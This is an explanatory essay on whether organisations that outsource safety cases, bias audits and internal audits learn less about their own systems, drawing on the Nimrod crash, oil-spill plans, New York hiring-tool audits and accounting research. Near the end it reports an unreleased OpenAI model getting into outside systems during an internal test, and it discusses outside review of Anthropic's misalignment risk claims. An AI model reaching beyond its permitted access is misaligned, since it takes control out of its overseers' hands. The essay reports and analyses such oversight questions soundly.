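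This evidence doesn't prove that asking an AI assistant for explanations causes learning, because people who choose to ask may already be more curious. It does suggest that the rule "staff must write it themselves" is too crude. The lender's engineers might learn more by questioning a good AI draft for an afternoon than by writing a dull entry unaided.

### The Nimrod safety case

The experiments last an hour or a week. The best-known case of what happens over years is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel, most likely from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, had leaked onto a very hot duct in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer had fitted the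 hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the hazard had been in the design for years.

The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod that should have caught the danger. It took almost four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, did the first two phases. A project team at the ministry managed the contract and did the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser.

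*The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the inquiry's report, written by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, is scathing about all three organisations. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was among them. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards were unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team had a fairly junior person manage the project, didn't read the reports carefully, and in Haddon-Cave's phrase "outsourced its thinking". Almost everybody involved assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

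Haddon-Cave returned to the subject in a talk to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The ministry accepted it during a PowerPoint session. The aircraft had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s, so a maintainer at Kinloss who had to write an entry on leaking fuel and hot pipes would at least have started from experience. That might not have been enough, because people had also grown used to the leaks.

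In the review, Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house, give front-line crews and maintainers a major part in writing them, and keep them short. Haddon-Cave also wanted to call them "risk cases", because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to succeed. A few years earlier, at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, a senior railway inspector had said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and other executives said they had been surprised at how valuable their employees' contributions were. This is testimony without measurements, but several experienced people reached the same view separately.

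The lesson has influenced regulation. The MAA External Audit Panel records that the government set up an independent regulator for military air safety in April 2010. *MASSC Issue 3* is that regulator's manual. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

The XV230 crash is limited evidence about outsourcing, because inquiries look into aircraft that crash, and nobody investigates the contractor-written safety cases of aircraft that don't. The ministry was also going through years of cuts and reorganisation, with a target of reducing costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave's chapter on this, reproduced as UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, describes how management failed to track fuel leaks or analyse earlier duct failures. A ministry under that much pressure might have produced a poor safety case with its own staff too.

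An AI developer is in one way worse off than the ministry, because a compliance vendor typically knows nothing about a customer's model before the contract starts, whereas BAE Systems had the aircraft's design history and still missed the hazard. But the developer employs the people who designed its model and can ask them, while the ministry was flying a plane that another company had designed.

### Five oil-spill plans

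In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people, and oil from BP's well began pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. Two months later a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives questioned the heads of five oil companies (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, 2010). The committee had asked BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell for their plans for dealing with a spill. Each plan was more than 500 pages long. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said the plans overlapped by 90%. Their covers had the same pictures in different colours.

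One contractor, The Response Group, had written all five companies' plans. Four of the plans discussed how to protect walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for three million years. Three gave a telephone number for Peter Lutz, a marine scientist at the University of Miami who had died in 2005, four years before one of those plans was filed. The plans also covered sea lions and seals, which don't live in the Gulf either, according to a news report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The companies submitted the plans with their applications to drill, and the federal regulator approved every one, the Press Herald reported. Anybody who knew the Gulf's wildlife would have spotted the walruses, so probably nobody with that knowledge at the contractor, the companies or the regulator had read that page carefully.

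Other errors were more serious. According to BP's plan, the company was ready for a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. At the time of the hearing, the estimate for the leak had reached about 40,000 barrels a day, and BP was capturing 15,000.

Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, gave a reasonable defence of the similarity between the plans. The companies shared boats, floating barriers and skimmers, so their plans would naturally look alike, and he thought the industry needed one joint plan. He said the walruses came from a broader study of marine mammals and that regulations prescribed much of the rest, but he agreed that the walruses were an embarrassment. Shared equipment explains why the plans described it in the same way, but not why no company checked the names and phone numbers of the people it would call in an emergency.

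One part of ExxonMobil's plan was distinctive. Representative Bart Stupak pointed out that the plan had a 40-page appendix on dealing with the press, including 13 drafted press releases, but nine pages on removing oil. The company could apparently produce detailed, tailored documents when it cared about the subject.

The five companies did know something about safety. At the same hearing, Tillerson readily listed what ExxonMobil would have done differently on BP's well: use a different casing design and a different cement, test the cement before removing the heavy drilling fluid, and install a locking ring before going further. He had the benefit of hindsight, and ExxonMobil, as a rival, had every reason to distance itself from BP, but this was detailed engineering knowledge that did not come from the spill plan. The engineers' reply about tax returns applies fairly well here, because companies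 drill wells all the time and find out quickly when they do it badly.

The companies hardly ever have to deal with a huge spill on the seabed. Writing the plan was one of their few chances to think the problem through, and they had paid somebody else to do it. An AI developer's files probably divide in a similar way. Its engineers will learn about the recruitment tool's everyday accuracy from customers whether or not they write anything down. They will learn much less from customers about rare failures, or about what to do when the tool has been rejecting every applicant from one country. If a vendor writes the text on those subjects, it is more likely that nobody at the developer will think them through.

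### Home-made documents can be hollow too

The Nimrod case also contains the best evidence against simply bringing the writing in-house. When BAE Systems handed over its unfinished work, the ministry's own team had to rate the remaining risks. The team wrongly rated the most important one, Hazard H73, as "tolerable", and that hazard later destroyed XV230.

Haddon-Cave found twelve faults in military safety cases generally, and only two are mainly about who writes them: routine outsourcing and the lack of input from the people who operate the equipment. The others include excessive length, obscure language, equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards, and a tendency to end up on a shelf. Safety cases written by employees can have all of these faults too. Haddon-Cave also cites Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who warned against safety cases that gloss over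 awkward facts because redesigning the product would cost too much. Staff may be more tempted to do this than an outsider, since the product and the deadline are theirs.

Copying is easy in-house as well. An engineer can change the date on last year's file or reuse another team's list of risks. Staff who want to investigate can do so more easily than a vendor, but writing the documents in-house doesn't ensure that they will. The lender's engineer can open the code that fills in the zeros or ask the colleague who wrote it, while a vendor has to request access and may not know what to ask for.

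It is hard to say how often documents written in-house work better, even in industries that have used them for decades. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, argues that operators should own their safety cases and can then fit them to their own circumstances, and credits the North Sea's safety case rules with ending a run of major accidents. But those rules can't be the whole explanation, because Britain made other changes after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. Representative Fred Upton mentioned at the 2010 hearing that it had also split up the enforcement agency. Habli (2020), in *Safety Cases*, was still asking how and under what circumstances safety cases serve their purpose, and what kind of research could show it.

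AI companies are now adopting safety cases anyway. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced in November that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model now needs a review before staff can use it and another before release. OpenAI is closer to its systems than the Nimrod's contractors were to the aircraft at Kinloss. But its models could draft a long, persuasive safety case very quickly, so it could repeat the ministry's mistake without hiring anybody.

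Telling staff to write the documents themselves may not prevent this. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers made the instructions more explicit, and about a quarter still used it. Those programmers were paid online workers with little reason to care about Trio, but an engineer facing a deadline may not care much more about a risk file.

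## Do bought bias dashboards and audits teach developers about their systems?

A bias dashboard has a clear advantage over ready-made text because its numbers come from the developer's own system. The lender's engineers found the problem with the zeros by comparing predictions with repayments, and a dashboard can make the same kind of comparison every night. But those engineers chose what to compare, whereas the vendor or a regulator has usually made that choice for a bought dashboard.

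### How records become a ratio

The software starts with a table that has one row per applicant. Each row gives the person's sex and ethnicity, if the company knows them, and what the tool did with the application. The software sorts the rows into groups and calculates the selection rates and impact ratios.

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This is a rule of thumb and not the legal test, so an employer with a ratio of 0.9 can still face a discrimination claim. Vendors like the rule because it gives a dashboard an obvious point at which to turn from green to red.

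Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. The most detailed public rules are those for the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which makes employers commission bias audits of their hiring software. These rules require comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

Choosing which outcome to count is harder. Many tools only score applicants, and the employer sets the cut-off. For these tools, New York's rules count the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*,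 criticise the median because employers set their own cut-offs and rarely set them there. A developer who knows its customers' cut-offs would test at those scores.

Auditors can interpret even the instruction to divide by the highest rate in different ways. Of the 116 New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 54% contained at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors differed over which groups were eligible for the comparison.

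### A ratio that passes and two that fail

Suppose a customer of the recruitment company uses its tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the dashboard shows a ratio of 0.85 and a green light. Somebody then splits the applicants by job.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All jobs | 200 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 | 20% | 17% | 0.85 for women |
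| Engineering | 150 of 600 | 30 of 200 | 25% | 15% | 0.60 for women |
| Sales | 50 of 400 | 140 of 800 | 12.5% | 17.5% | 0.71 for men |

The tool favours men for engineering jobs and women for sales jobs, and the two gaps partly cancel out. Both are large enough to take seriously. If the tool treated men and women alike in engineering, chance would typically put their rates about 3.4 percentage points apart,

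√(0.225 × 0.775 × (1/600 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.034,

and they are 10 points apart. In sales the gap is 5 points, where chance would typically produce 2.2. The company-wide gap of 3 points is less than twice what chance would typically produce, so an analyst who saw only the top row could reasonably leave it alone.

The top row can also change when the tool hasn't. If women apply in the same pattern as men next year, 600 for engineering and 400 for sales, and the tool selects them at the same rate for each job as before, it picks 90 women for engineering and 70 for sales. That is 16% overall, and the ratio drops from 0.85 to 0.80. An engineer who gets the alert will probably search for a recent change to the model and find none.

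Several people might think of splitting the data by job because of things they know that aren't in a table of applicants' sex and outcomes. An engineer might remember that the tool scores applicants by their resemblance to the customer's past hires, and that the customer's engineers are mostly men and its sales staff mostly women. An account manager might know that the two departments set their own cut-offs. A recruiter might have noticed who keeps appearing on the shortlists.

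To find the split, the vendor would need at least the job title in every row and a way to tell that "platform specialist II" is an engineering job. To explain it, the vendor would also need each department's cut-off and some information about the data used to train the tool. The remedy depends on the cause. The developer may have to retrain the model if past hiring caused the split, but if the engineering department set an odd cut-off, the customer can change it in an afternoon.

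A vendor with the job column could have software, or an AI agent, test every possible split. This would find the engineering problem, along with many false alarms. For example, if a job has 20 male and 20 female applicants, selecting four men and three women gives a ratio of 0.75, though the difference is only one person. Someone who knows the jobs would still have to decide which of 200 flagged results to investigate.

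New York's published audits often lack the information a reader needs to do this. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job or position in 62% of them. The rules also let an auditor pool records from several employers and different kinds of job, as long as they all used the same tool. So the records behind a published ratio of 0.85 could easily include an engineering department like the one in the table.

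Missing answers are another problem, because many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people left the question blank, the group's true selection rate could be as low as

*s* / (*a* + *x*)

if all the missing people belong to the group and the tool rejected every one, or as high as

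(*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

if it selected them all. Suppose another 200 people applied to the customer without stating their sex. The women's rate could then lie anywhere from 170 / 1,200, about 14%, to 370 / 1,200, about 31%. Measured against the men's 20%, the green 0.85 could really be 0.71 or 1.54.

These are extremes, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, because the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. But 83% of the New York audits were missing sex or race data for some applicants, and a few were missing it for far more people than they covered. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resemble the known ones. The company can narrow the range more easily than an outsider, because it knows what the tool did with each of the 200 applications and may know why people skipped the question.

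### What engineers do with a fairness toolkit

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched people who build machine-learning systems use Fairlearn, which Microsoft started, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 for the first time. Both toolkits are free code libraries, but they calculate much the same numbers as a commercial dashboard.

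Eleven people completed the study. All had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a toolkit. Before the interview, each used records of about 650 Portuguese secondary school pupils to build a model predicting who needed extra tutoring. They then spent roughly half an hour with the two toolkits, chose one, and used it on their own model while thinking aloud.

Most participants copied code straight from the tutorials. Only one tried to reason about what a particular fairness measure or choice of groups would imply for the pupils. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories after discovering that the toolkits supported that better. One data scientist explained that the switch made the example code easier to follow. Only two participants objected in principle to changing the question to suit the tool.

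Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring it. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness", and it often fails because other information reveals the attribute. In the recruitment tool, a career break or the name of a women's college could reveal an applicant's sex, but none of the seven considered this.

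One of the more perceptive remarks came from a former teacher, who suspected, without any help from the toolkit, that parents' education might affect how teachers saw a pupil. Several other participants said they would want to consult education specialists, lawyers or whoever had collected the data before going further.

Participants liked the dashboard that Fairlearn had at the time. Two said it let them scan quickly for possible problems, and one of them had felt uneasy about the toolkit until the charts showed what it was doing. Others thought the charts would help them explain the issue to managers. The dashboard therefore offers some learning, including to people who would never read the code.

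Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, which 56 people answered at least in part. Of the 39 who gave reasons for exploring a toolkit, 32 chose learning about fairness concepts. But of the 24 who answered a question about their habits at work, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. People may want to learn from a tool but not have time to.

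The study probably underestimates what engineers would do with their own system, because Deng and colleagues deliberately chose data that the participants didn't know. It may overestimate the average engineer's interest, since the participants were volunteers who already cared about fairness. Nobody tested what the participants had learned. The sessions do show that people who don't know the data tend to accept a tool's defaults, and an engineer newly hired two years after the purchase is in the same position.

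### What New York's compulsory audits produced

New York City's Local Law 144 is the largest attempt so far to make companies buy this kind of evidence. Since July 2023, an employer in the city that relies on certain automated tools to hire or promote people has had to get an independent auditor to test each tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to fix or stop using a tool that does badly.

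The duties fall on employers, although most of them rent the software from a developer. The city can regulate local employers but has little power over software companies elsewhere. So the employer pays for the audit, and the developer, which could change the model, may only hand over data. If a customer of the recruitment company commissioned an audit, the recruitment company's engineers might never read it.

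Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Auditors constantly had difficulty getting data. Developers worried about trade secrets and applicants' privacy, and non-disclosure agreements in some of their contracts with employers blocked access. One auditor described having to be fairly aggressive with a developer to get the records. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), New York City's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

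The auditors also told Groves and colleagues that some clients had concluded their system couldn't be biased because they had never collected applicants' sex or ethnicity. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is roughly half male and half female. Neither the auditor nor the client would learn anything about the tool from an audit that used those figures.

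Another auditor said the guidance barely mentioned how to choose the records, so anybody acting in bad faith could easily pick ones that gave "stellar results". Interviewees also disagreed about whether auditors may give advice. Some helped clients reduce the bias they found, while others thought doing so would compromise their independence and that an auditor should only issue a grade. A client who received only a grade would learn that a number was low but would have to find the reason alone.

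About three-quarters of the 44 published reports that Gerchick and colleagues found used real applicants' records, and 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In some cases the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. If the sample is large, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1, whatever the tool does. One report based only on test data had a traffic-light display with every light green.

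JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audit reports on tools from the developer HireVue that had many identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues thought the figures probably came from the same underlying analyses. Pooled data could be an innocent explanation. But an employer can comply by posting an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, and such an audit can't reveal a problem in the employer's engineering department.

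Auditors themselves have doubts about the test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who carry out these audits, argues that a purely mathematical view of bias misses some of its effects and is not enough to prevent discrimination. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reported problems with data requirements and impact ratios that their company, Eticas, encountered while building software to automate the city's test. Automation is useful because it makes the required ratios easier to produce, but it does not change which ratios are produced.

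### Paying for an audit and keeping it private

Very few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls within the law's definition. Of 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

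Nearly all the published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the cutoff in the four-fifths test. Gerchick and colleagues, using a later and larger collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The figures differ partly because the second counts audits, and one audit may report dozens of ratios. Still, auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fail the test, which suggests that the worst results stay private.

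Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues think lawyers may have recommended this. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue or prompt a federal investigation that costs far more. By the same reasoning, some employers may prefer not to commission an audit at all, because a company can't be made to hand over a finding it never had.

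So the law may discourage some companies from learning about their tools. But an employer that doesn't publish a bad audit has still read it, and may know more than one that publishes a favorable result from pooled data. The number of published audits therefore measures disclosure and is a poor measure of what employers know.

Enforcement of the law has been weak. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt summarise the details in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Most of the comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department, and one caller was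 advised to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found hardly any problems. The comptroller found 17 potential violations at the same companies, some concerning the quality of the audit or the independence of the auditor.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. The gap between the two reviews is still instructive. The regulator had the documents but lacked the expertise or the time to see what was wrong with them. A company might have the same problem with a report from its vendor.

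The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will use the city's technology office to help review audits, and will ask more often for system documentation and demonstrations of tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. That may produce more audits, but whether employers and developers learn more from them will depend partly on whether the department asks about the tool or only checks that the report exists.

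### When an audit does teach the company something

Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had seen clients learn. One said that clients who had been "frugal" with their data gave full access once early results pointed to a problem. Another compared clients' reactions to grief: they first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result. A low ratio seems to have made these companies curious about something they would otherwise have ignored.

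Audits also prompted some companies to write down what AI they used. The auditor who described the stages of grief said that clients ended up with a single document about their system and a shared vocabulary for discussing it. Another thought that this showed ordinary staff they were entitled to a say in how the company used AI. These accounts come from people who sell audits and often also sell advice on responsible AI. None describes a developer changing a hiring tool because of what the auditor found.

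Published audits that omit version numbers can't show why a tool's results changed from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues found audits from both 2023 and 2024 for 13 combinations of employer and tool, but without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a changed impact ratio meant a changed tool, different applicants or a different choice of data. Developers sometimes commission audits of their own products. These are the most likely to reach the engineers, but they have the same problem.

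In a clearer case outside hiring, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018 tested three companies' products for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The products did well on average, but when the researchers split the results by skin colour and sex together, they found that the products made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. In a follow-up, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found that all three companies had released new versions that made far fewer of these mistakes.

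As in the engineering and sales example, an acceptable average had hidden the problem, and outsiders found it by breaking the results down by the right groups. The companies' engineers could work out what to do with the result, but the companies hadn't bought the audit. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the groups and assembled the photographs themselves, and published the results without needing anybody's permission.

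## Does what outside assessors learn stay in the company?

The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru tested got the findings for free and had engineers who could act on them. An assessor with inside access learns a lot more, such as which department answers questions slowly or which written procedure staff don't follow, but much of this never reaches the report and leaves with the assessor. Accountants have argued for decades about who benefits from this kind of knowledge, because American companies could once hire the same firm to audit their accounts and check their controls.

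### Why US law keeps two auditors apart

A listed company has an external auditor, an independent accounting firm that gives investors an opinion on its accounts. Before 2002, the company could also outsource its internal audit to that firm. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) banned this, and *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Prawitt, Sharp and Wood, 2012) sets out the arguments for and against the ban.

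The argument for keeping external and internal audit separate is that fees buy leniency, which accounting researchers call "economic bonding". Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year for auditing a company's accounts and another $2 million for running its internal audit. A partner who refuses to approve optimistic revenue figures risks losing $3 million instead of $1 million. The firm would also be relying on controls that its own staff had tested, and might not check their work closely.

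The argument against the ban is knowledge spillover. Suppose a retailer has 40 warehouses, and the manager of one of them reports stock that doesn't exist. An external auditor who visits four warehouses at random has a 10% chance of visiting that one. If the auditor's firm has also spent a year running the retailer's internal audit, it may know that three warehouses always send in their stock counts late, and it will visit those first. If the dishonest manager runs one of the three, the auditor will probably discover the false report.

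The retailer's accounts become more accurate, but its finance staff may never hear about the late counts. If the retailer changes auditors the following year, it keeps only what the old firm wrote down for it.

### What the accounting studies measured

Prawitt and colleagues tested the two arguments on companies from before the ban. An early version of their study used data on 166 listed companies from 2000 to 2002. Information on the companies' internal audit came from surveys by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's association. A risk-analytics firm supplied scores for how likely each company was to have poor financial reporting, including the risk that shareholders would sue or that the company would have to correct its published accounts. In the published study, Prawitt and colleagues call this "accounting risk", meaning the risk that the financial statements contain misleading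 or fraudulent numbers.

Companies that had outsourced internal audit work to their external auditor had lower accounting risk than companies that kept it entirely in-house or outsourced it to a different firm. The comparison with a different firm is more useful here, because if professional methods or an outside perspective explained the result, that firm should have done about as well. The benefit seems to have depended on the same firm doing the internal audit work and auditing the accounts. This is decent evidence that knowledge spilled over to the auditor, but hardly any evidence that it spilled over to the client.

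The companies chose their own arrangements, so something else about them could explain the difference. In *Corporate governance, audit quality, and the Sarbanes-Oxley act*, Abbott, Parker and colleagues (2007) examined one possibility, the quality of the companies' boards. They separated routine internal audit work, which recurs every year and gives the auditor a steady income, from one-off work such as special projects and computing advice. They expected the routine work to encourage leniency and the one-off work to improve the audit.

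Companies with independent, active and expert audit committees (the board members who oversee the auditors) were less likely to give routine work to the external auditor. They were no less likely to give it one-off projects, and committee quality was unrelated to how companies used other outside firms. If good committees also keep accounts honest, companies that gave routine work to their auditor should have looked worse on average. Prawitt and colleagues found that companies that outsourced to the auditor looked better, so weak boards can't easily explain their result. Differences in company size or complexity might still explain it.

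Abbott and colleagues measured what careful boards choose, not what anybody learned. Boards may have had a second reason to be wary, which the study did not test. Someone who tests the same payments every month learns how the company really pays its bills, so routine testing is probably where an in-house team gets much of its practice.

Evidence for the leniency argument comes from 2004, the first year of reports under section 404. Chan, Lee and Seow (2008), in *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, compared 56 companies that at first missed their material weaknesses and had to amend their reports with 344 companies that reported theirs the first time. All 400 had weak controls, so this is close to a comparison between companies that knew their weaknesses and companies that didn't.

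Companies were more likely to have missed their weaknesses if a larger share of what they paid their auditor was for non-audit work, and less likely if their audit committee met more often. The fee result fits the leniency argument, although the ban was in force by then, so the extra fees must have been for services it didn't cover. Large companies and clients of the Big Four accounting firms also missed their weaknesses more often, so some of this may reflect how hard big companies are to check. And because management and the auditor had both missed the weaknesses, the comparison can't show whether the auditor was lenient or neither side understood the controls.

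Failing to spot a material weakness can be serious. *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud*, by Brooks, describes research by Donelson, Ege and McInnis, who found that 11% of auditors' opinions from 2004 to 2007 reported a material weakness. Only 3% of the companies with a reported weakness were later accused of accounting fraud, but they were 90% more likely to be accused than the average firm, which implies an average rate of about 1.6%. Most of the frauds came from faults at the top, such as having no independent internal auditor who reported to the board, and few came from lapses like a missing second signature on a cheque.

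None of these researchers asked a client's own staff what they knew. They measured risk scores, amended reports and accusations of fraud, all of which can improve while the staff learn nothing. An external auditor might catch the same mistake every March, and the finance department might correct it and make it again the following January. The staff could also learn things that never affect the accounts. When early results of the internal audit study came out, Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, objected that internal auditors also look at operational, strategic and compliance risks, and know better than anyone else in a company where its risks lie. Chambers was speaking for the profession, but his point about scope is fair. For an AI developer it is probably the more important point, because the knowledge that matters is mostly operational.

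### Magnum Hunter's consultant

Magnum Hunter Resources was a Texas oil company that grew quickly in 2010 and 2011, partly by buying other businesses. Its accounting department couldn't keep up and stopped finishing its monthly accounts on time. The company had hired an accounting firm for consulting and internal audit, and Joseph Allred, a partner there, led the work of documenting and testing the company's controls. According to the SEC (2016), Allred found "inadequate and inappropriately aligned staffing" in the accounting department. The problem also delayed his tests.

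In February 2012 Allred warned that the potential for error in such a rushed department presented "substantial risk", but concluded that the problem wasn't a material weakness. Wayne Gray, the partner who led the external audit at a different firm, noticed the same staffing problem, recognised that it made an undetected error more likely, and came to the same conclusion. The chief financial officer, Ronald Ormand, and the chief accounting officer, David Krueger, also knew the department was under strain. Magnum Hunter told investors that it had no material weaknesses.

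The company had argued that its accounts contained no actual material error. According to WilmerHale's summary of the case, the SEC rejected this argument because a material weakness requires only a reasonable possibility of such an error. Compliance Week (2016) noted that the SEC did not allege any accounting anomalies in the periods concerned, although the company later restated its results and went bankrupt. In the settlement, Magnum Hunter agreed to pay $250,000, Ormand $25,000 and Allred $15,000, while Krueger and Gray accepted suspensions from practising before the SEC. None of them admitted or denied the findings, which included that the consultant had caused the two executives' violations.

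Allred's knowledge stayed in the company, since Allred had put the warning in writing and the executives already suspected it. But the company also had a respectable outside opinion that the problem fell below the legal threshold, and it could act on that instead. The Ministry of Defence's team did something similar when it rated the Nimrod's fire hazard as "tolerable". An assessor may describe a danger accurately in a report but give it a mild label, and busy managers tend to read the label rather than the description.

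One enforcement case can't show how often this happens. Krueger, an employee, also misjudged the problem, so in-house testing might not have helped.

### Staffing an audit three ways

AI developers face a similar choice about who should check their controls, but they have fewer rules to follow. Gomez and colleagues rated the risks of in-house, co-sourced and outsourced internal audit for companies that build the most advanced models. The table gives their ratings, except for the last column, which is an inference from the accounting evidence and their description of each arrangement.

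| Arrangement | Risk to independence | Risk of lacking expertise | Risk to information security | Risk of cost and rigidity | Who probably keeps the knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | The company, until its auditors leave |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low | The company's chief audit executive, and any staff who work beside the specialists |
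| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium | The outside firm, apart from what it puts in its reports |

These are considered opinions, not measurements. In-house auditors see the same teams every week and can check months later whether anyone fixed a fault. People outside the company may doubt their independence, and an engineer who joins the audit team may end up auditing a safeguard they helped build. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for such engineers. Outside firms look more independent, but less so if they also sell the client consulting or software, as Thoropass and many other compliance vendors do.

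Co-sourcing gets the best ratings, partly because of how it handles secrets. The company's own auditors can look at the most sensitive material, while the outside specialists work from verified checklists and answers. This limits what both groups learn, because the specialists can't notice something odd in material they never see, and the company's auditors may lack the skill to notice it.

When Monzo brought most of its internal audit in-house, its new employees had to learn what the outside firm knew about the bank or work it out again. Any years when the employees and the firm worked side by side would have been a natural time to pass on that knowledge, but nobody has published an account of whether this happened.

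How long the knowledge lasts also depends on the subject. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about governance, such as who may approve a release, to stay accurate the longest. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people find new ways around its safeguards and the company replaces the model. The leading developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. An assessor's results on the first would then be mostly of historical interest. The ability to assess the next model would still be valuable, but under full outsourcing the assessor has that ability.

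### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic, which give an unusually detailed picture of outsiders at work in an AI company. The first, in 2025, relied largely on the company's written answers. METR is a non-profit, and it took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. The fee argument therefore applies only weakly to METR, but Anthropic also controls access, which METR may want more than money.

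Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long chapter on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something its developers didn't intend. The chapter rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to do harm without being noticed. Another is that the company expects little harm from severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that appears only in particular situations. The chapter concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026.

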